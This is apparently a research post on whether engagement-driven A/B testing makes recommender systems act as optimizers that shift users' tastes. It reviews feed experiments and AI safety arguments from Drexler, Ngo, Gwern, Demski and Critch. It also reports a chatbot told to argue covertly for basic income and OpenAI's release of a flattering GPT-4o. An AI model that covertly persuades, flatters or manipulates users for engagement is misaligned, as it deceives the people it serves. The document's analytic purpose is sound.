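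| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, with 95% interval | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

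One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so the team added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never had a conversation that mentioned it. But the effect was also small among people who heard the argument because of the experiment, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

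There is also no clear evidence that the influence built up. None of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks found a significant effect, although they were too imprecise to rule out slow growth towards the small final figure. The effect also looked larger among people who'd had a suitable conversation in the last day than among those who'd had one in the last week. This hints that it fades, but Velez and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't causal. The experiment therefore doesn't support the assumption, made in the earlier example of a taste-shifting version, that the effect grows every day.

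Open persuasion had a more lasting effect. In a separate test, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and told it to take a favourable view of social media with half of them. That half's attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60 per cent of the shift remained three weeks later.

An A/B test for engagement would have given no reason to choose the covert version. People in that group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot just as much, but they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. This is a problem for a company that wants to promote a particular opinion. Selecting for engagement would instead favour any change in users that increased use, whatever opinion it involved.

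A feed also has many more chances to influence people than this chatbot did. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, and before the feed changed, about a tenth of these, or roughly 17 a day, were hostile political content. The covert group averaged two or three conversations about basic income in eight weeks. The small effect of covert argument in a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that slow influence through a feed would also be small.

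### Why some experiments find effects and others don't

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. On X, participants changed their views on current issues without becoming more partisan or more hostile to the other party. Long-held loyalties are presumably harder to shift in seven weeks than views on a recent news story. This can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings about the other party in a week by changing exposure to the posts most likely to affect those feelings. In the Meta study, a chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and their effects could have cancelled out.

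An experiment's result also depends on how long its participants have already used the feed. When Google measured how people learn to ignore adverts, the effect levelled off over time. If a feed's influence does the same, someone who has used it for years has already changed about as much as they will. Removing the algorithm for a few weeks then shows only how fast that change reverses, which could be very slowly if the person still follows the same accounts. So if switching off an algorithm has no measurable effect, it may never have influenced anyone, or its influence may be lasting. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that a different kind of feed can still influence long-term users a little.

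Many studies are also too small to detect effects as small as those Stray and colleagues reported. By the sample-size formula used earlier, reliably detecting a shift of 0.027 standard deviations takes about 22,000 people in each group, or fewer if researchers adjust for people's earlier answers, as that team did. A single launch changes a feed far less than any of these experiments did. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds is closer to a long-term holdout, because it measures the combined effect of every launch that shaped the ranking.

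All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so creators had no reason to post differently and participants' friends kept sharing what they always had. Both could change if a platform changed everyone's feed. European political parties, for example, told Facebook that its new weights had made their posts more negative. Stray and colleagues expect their methods to reduce hostility more if a platform adopts them, because creators would have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier counts as constructive.

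Simulations can roughly estimate what happens when everyone's feed changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed for all users and finds an average fall of 1.5 retweets per user, though engagement rose in about a third of the months modelled. In the model, people can see only influential accounts they have already retweeted, so it leaves out the new follows that seem to have mattered on X.

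### Taste in content

People's tastes and opinions can change separately. Someone might come to enjoy angry political videos without thinking worse of the other party, or change their mind about Ukraine and keep watching the same videos. A/B testing for engagement would act on the enjoyment, and would favour a change of opinion only if it made people use the platform more. Few of these studies measured whether people's taste in content had changed.

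The accounts people followed on X come closest to showing that an algorithm changed their tastes. A new follow shows that someone wanted to see more of an account, and the experiment shows that the algorithm caused the follow. But the person may always have liked that sort of account and not known about this one, in which case the algorithm served an existing taste. The shift in political views was concentrated among Republicans and independents, who were probably already more receptive to conservative posts. People also keep getting posts from an account they follow, whether or not they still enjoy them.

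The Bluesky result is some evidence against a large, rapid change in taste. People saw much more outrage for eight weeks, but their liking and sharing didn't change significantly. If the three groups were equal in size, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 standard deviations or more. People could also have started liking different posts without changing how many they liked.

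Researchers already have most of what they need for a more direct test. Stray and colleagues' extension recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions over six months. Researchers could use a similar extension to show both groups an identical feed for two weeks at the end of an experiment, as Google did with adverts, and compare which posts they chose. This could reveal a large change in taste. Detecting a 1 per cent difference in time spent would probably need a platform's cooperation, because it would require 160,000 people in each group, 17 times Stray and colleagues' entire sample.

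## Whether the whole system acts as an optimizer

Early work on AI safety mostly pictured advanced AI as a single agent that plans how to achieve a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general capability comes from many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a sentence or designing a circuit. One such task is developing new services, so the collection could grow to do anything a general agent could do, without anyone building such an agent.

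Drexler had far more capable systems in mind than a video feed. But a recommender system already has this structure, since its parts have narrow tasks and a separate development process builds, tests and replaces them. That makes it an early test of how much safety comes from dividing a system into parts.

### Why a collection of services need not be an agent

A utility maximizer gives every outcome a score and always picks the action with the highest expected score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must act like this. Drexler gives several reasons to doubt that a group of rational AI systems would also act as one large maximizer, which people discussing AI safety had often assumed.

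Even a system that never acts, or acts only once, meets the theorem's conditions, because it has no chance to be inconsistent. X's predictor can also be perfectly consistent without pursuing any outcome in the world.

A system whose parts each maximize something also doesn't necessarily maximize anything as a whole. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities, and rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. Designers can make parts work against each other, as X does when its policy checks remove posts that the predictor scored highly. Parts that are fixed functions can't bargain with each other or adapt to another part's purpose.

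These are good arguments against the claim that a system of services must be an agent, but they leave open whether some process is shaping a particular system towards one goal. An A/B test provides a single score for the whole system, which Drexler says such a collection lacks. Teams at Kuaishou may compete for screen space, but the company can still judge the combined system by total time in the app.

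Drexler also argues that strong optimization can confine a system to its task. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its design leaves out whatever racing doesn't require. This makes a system safer if its objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes resource use and side effects on people. Distant effects then don't improve the system's score, so optimization doesn't favor them.

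X's short-sighted predictor fits this description well, but an engagement test meets fewer of the conditions. The test usually lasts only a week or two, but it counts every extra minute regardless of how the tested version produced it, and it counts side effects only if someone has set a guardrail for them. Removing unneeded abilities doesn't help much. A component would need extra capacity to plan how to change someone's tastes, but a value model could change them by accident with its existing weights.

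### Advice that people accept

Drexler warns of "seductive services that are detrimental, yet welcomed by their targets". Comfortable filter bubbles and games tuned to be more addictive were already examples in 2019. Drexler also warns that services working together could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, because there is no sharp line between maximizing utility and reacting in ways shaped by "blind evolution".

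Drexler also warns that if developers succeed or fail by the demand for what their systems produce, competition will favor the most appealing advice, which will often be harmful. To explain the danger, he distinguishes two ways of optimizing an adviser. Let *a* be a piece of advice, A the event that the client follows it, and V the value of the result, which is zero if the client ignores the advice.

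Optimized for results: E[V | a] = P(A | a) × E[V | A, a]

Optimized for results given acceptance: E[V | A, a]

Suppose an honest plan is worth 100 to a client who follows it, but only 30 per cent of clients would follow it. A worse plan, presented attractively, is worth 60, and 70 per cent would follow it. An adviser optimized for results would choose the worse plan, which scores 42 (70 per cent of 60) against 30 for the honest one. An adviser optimized for results given acceptance would choose the honest plan, which scores 100 against 60. The second adviser gains nothing by making its advice more persuasive, because its score doesn't include the chance of acceptance.

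Drexler doesn't apply this to A/B tests, but it seems to follow that an engagement test is on the side of results. For each day of a test,

average minutes per user = P(user opens the app) × E[minutes | user opens the app]

The first factor is a form of acceptance, and a version can win by raising it. From the second day on, both factors can also depend on the version's earlier effects on the user. The second factor measures minutes instead of value to the user, so it isn't Drexler's safer objective either.

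A company couldn't fix this by measuring only the people who accept, because a version that drove lighter users away would then look better, as in the earlier example. It would have to estimate how much the same people would gain from using each version. A recommender also can't ignore acceptance completely, since a superb lecture that one person in 10,000 would open is a poor use of the top slot. Drexler suggests that advisers offer several options with the benefits and drawbacks of each. This would work better for choosing between feeds than for a video that starts automatically.

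### Pressure to merge the parts and remove the people

In *Comments on CAIS*, a 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepts that narrow services will probably take over many difficult jobs before anyone builds one system that can do them all, but he doubts that the services would stay narrow. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He adds that people aren't good at dividing up complex tasks, so systems that learn their own internal structure tend to do better.

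Ngo expects companies to remove people who slow down decisions, then merge the services into one system, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Even without a merger, some service would have to choose and combine the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out long plans, so it would be harder to limit than a translation service.

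Evidence from recommender systems partly supports the view that the whole system acts as an optimizer. Kuaishou has merged much of its chain of models into a single generative model, and YouTube now uses AI agents for most of its search for better configurations. But people still choose the agents' metrics, and nothing published about the agents suggests that they make long-term plans of their own.

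*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that systems able to act will outcompete those that only give information. A system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more efficiently. Human checks also limit speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, making everything else instant only doubles the speed.

One of Gwern's examples is YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state", rather than recommend familiar content. So at least one engineer saw changing users as part of the benefit. But a "different state" could mean that people discover new interests, and the launch's success doesn't show that changed tastes caused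 the gain.

The essay also discusses Google Maps, which Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had offered as an example of a safe tool. Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and Karnofsky saw no single quantity that it was maximizing. Gwern replies that Google doubtless runs A/B tests on Maps to increase its use, which would make it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Both descriptions could be right, because Karnofsky is describing only the software that answers a request, while Gwern includes the company's tests.

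### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process tries many options, scores them and keeps a good one. Trying one option doesn't affect how good the others will be later. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path, and each move changes what it can do next.

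A single A/B test looks like selection, because the company runs several versions side by side and keeps the best. A series of tests is more like control, because each launch changes the users, the creators and the training data before the next test. Every trial also has real consequences, since the people in it are customers. Demski counts choosing among slot machines as control for this reason, even though the machines never change. LinkedIn's tuner, which sent more members to whichever weights currently looked best, faced much the same problem. Demski acknowledges that the distinction is informal and suggests that it may describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

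*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws a related distinction between searching a model of the world, as a route planner does, and searching the world itself, as water does when it flows downhill. Facebook's simulator searched a model, while live tests search the world and can pick up effects on users that nobody thought to model.

Whether the whole system is an optimizer depends on the definition. Under a strict definition that Demski discusses, an optimizer must search through possibilities internally, using an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer by this definition, although somebody optimized it to keep water in. X's feed searches for high-scoring posts, but nothing in its published design searches for ways to change a user. The testing process is a better candidate. At YouTube, the objective is written down and agents search for configurations that raise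 it.

Demski thinks this definition leaves out some powerful controllers, such as plants, which achieve complicated things without any explicit target. Drexler expects something similar in systems of services, which would tend to acquire resources and stay in use because of many local incentives, without an overall plan. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the botanical term for a plant's tendency to grow in a certain direction, such as towards light. Drexler compares calling them a will to saying that an economy has a will.

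Selection by A/B test also cannot trade a loss now for a larger gain later, an ability that makes agents dangerous. Suppose change A would reduce watch time by 0.1 per cent but shift tastes so that a later change, B, increased it by 0.5 per cent instead of 0.2. A planner would launch both and end up about 0.4 per cent ahead. A company that tested one change at a time would reject A and gain only 0.2 per cent from B. Selection can favour a short-term loss only if the larger gain arrives within the test. A component trained on long-term rewards could do this planning, though, and a test of a few weeks could then favour that component.

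### The argument, premise by premise

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more surviving copies than others. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* applies these conditions to AI development in general, and expects competition to produce "selfish" systems that are good at getting themselves reproduced. For recommender systems, the argument has five premises:

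1. Companies test versions that differ from each other.
2. Some versions change what users want more than others do, or in different directions.
3. Some of these changes raise the deciding metric during the test.
4. Companies keep the winners and build later versions on them.
5. Companies repeat this many times.

If all five hold, the system will come to change its users in ways that raise the metric, more than it would by chance, even if nobody intends it.

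The first premise is certainly true. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects to a broader version of the argument, saying that AIs won't acquire evolved goals such as self-preservation unless people breed them under "blind selection pressures". A/B tests are only partly blind. Engineers choose what to propose and which metric to use, but the test scores a version regardless of how it raises the metric. The argument also requires only a tendency to keep whatever increases engagement, not anything like self-preservation.

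The second premise has good evidence in advertising, where Google found that months of different treatment led to lasting changes in how readily people clicked. The evidence is weaker for taste in posts and videos, and the closest example is the accounts that people on X kept following. Two versions that show people different things will probably affect them at least slightly differently, but the size of the difference is uncertain because neighbouring versions usually differ much less than the feeds in these experiments did.

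The third premise is the weakest, because a change in users can easily lower engagement. For example, showing more adverts did well in Google's short tests because of the immediate effect, but it then led to ads blindness, an unwelcome by-product.

Google then changed its criterion to include predictions of what users would learn, so a version could win partly by making people more willing to click on adverts. All five premises then plausibly held in one part of a real business. But Google did this deliberately, and largely by showing better adverts. The example therefore shows that selection for changed users is possible, but not that it is usually hidden or harmful.

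On the fourth premise, companies generally launch the winners, but they also retune weights and sometimes replace whole models, so the code doesn't always last. A new recommender can still inherit its predecessor's effects through its users, who keep their follows, their habits and any new tastes. Because the company trains and tests the new system on their behaviour, a shift in taste could survive a complete rewrite. This may also give an established design an advantage over its rivals, which would look like Drexler's tropism towards staying in use.

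Repetition, the fifth premise, can turn a very weak bias in which versions launch into a clear trend. Suppose each proposal shifts tastes enough to raise or lower watch time by 0.03 per cent, with equal probability. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.10 percentage points for immediate effects and 0.04 for measurement error, the same invented figures as before, and that the company launches every version with a measured gain. About 61 per cent of launches would then shift tastes in the direction that raises watch time. Any one launch could easily do the opposite, but across 200 launches, about 122 would raise watch time this way and 78 would lower it, for a net rise of roughly 1.3 per cent.

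If the shifts were a tenth as large, the split would be about 102 to 98 and the net rise about 0.01 per cent. The argument is sound about the direction of the effect, but whether the effect matters depends on the size of the shifts, which no company has published for a feed.

### Three rival explanations

One alternative is that managers are the optimizer. They choose the metric, approve many of the launches and can change course, as Google did with its adverts and OpenAI did with its launch rules after releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o. This explains the system's goal better than how the system reaches it. Managers can set a goal, but selecting changes by their test results can lead to methods that none of the managers would have chosen. OpenAI's managers, for example, wanted a model that people liked and got a flattering one without asking for it.

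Managers may also have less freedom than this account implies. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that continue no matter who carries out the steps. It compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Getting one person to skip the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

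Critch was mainly concerned with companies that automate production until people lose control of it, but the idea also applies to a launch process. Replacing an engineer with an AI agent changes who proposes versions but not the criterion for launching them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and comments as tkgilbert, says that roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms. Meta's settlement over young people's safety fits this view, because part of the payment depends on what TikTok and Snap do.

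Critch advises against treating these processes as agents, and looks instead for the feedback that keeps them going. This leads to two kinds of remedy, which Critch considers complementary. The first improves each agent's goals, for example by giving a platform a better metric. The second reduces the competitive pressure on all the agents, for example with a rule that covers every platform. A better metric at one company is less likely to last if its competitors keep the old one.

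Another explanation is that recommender systems simply give users what they want. Most of the evidence from YouTube supports this, but readers' ratings of political tweets on Twitter count against it.

The remaining possibility is that users' tastes shift, but only as a side effect that doesn't help a version win its A/B test. These shifts would not consistently raise engagement, so they would partly cancel out over many launches.

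### What would tell them apart

Companies could separate these explanations with tests that they already know how to run. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Observation | Users get what they ask for | Shifts are by-products | Selection favours the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups return to the same version after each test | Little lasting difference | Launched and rejected versions leave similar changes | Launched versions leave more changes that raise use |
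| The company picks winners on day 28 instead of day 7 | Little lasting difference either way | About as much lasting change | More lasting change that raises use, if tastes shift slowly |
| The company blocks one way of raising engagement | Later winners supply the same thing another way, if people still want it | The shift returns only by chance | Later winners cause a similar lasting shift by another route |

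Comparing launched and rejected versions is the most direct test. Companies normally study only what they launch, but if every version changes people a little, the rejected ones show those changes without selection. With the invented shifts of 0.03 per cent, the average lasting effect would differ between the two sets by only about 0.013 percentage points. Under the earlier assumption about how much watch time varies, detecting that difference would take 200 launched and 200 rejected versions, each with about 15 million users per arm. Only the largest platforms could do this, and they would probably have to include people in several tests at once. Shifts ten times as large would be far easier to detect.

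The effect of test length is easier to study, because a 28-day test already contains a seven-day one. A company could list the versions that would have won on day 7 and those that won on day 28, then compare how much lasting change each set caused. If the day-28 winners caused more, as in the earlier worked example, longer tests would select more strongly for versions that change users. A change that grows during a test wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because under the by-product explanation users' tastes could also drift further every week without affecting which version wins.

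A company could test how robust the process is by blocking one way of raising engagement and checking whether later versions recover the loss another way. Facebook's removal of the extra weight on angry reactions is a poor example because it had no detectable effect on activity, so there was no loss to recover. TikTok's safeguard against runs of similar videos would be more informative if it reduced engagement, but the company hasn't published the result. The best design would keep two groups of users for a year, with the safeguard on in one and off in the other, and use separate tests to decide what to launch in each. If the protected group's feeds gradually filled with equally narrow material that the safeguard didn't detect, the tests would be selecting changes that get around it. The company would still need to return both groups to the same version to learn whether people's tastes had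 changed or the feed was meeting an existing demand.

None of these observations would show how much managers intended. To find out, a company could compare the reasons people gave for each change before its test with the change's lasting effects on users. If people often gave building a new habit or interest as a reason, the shifts were at least partly designed. Selection would be the better explanation if lasting effects kept appearing after winning changes that people had proposed only to improve predictions. YouTube's agents already record a reason for each change and the result of each test, so the company would only need to add a measurement of users afterwards.
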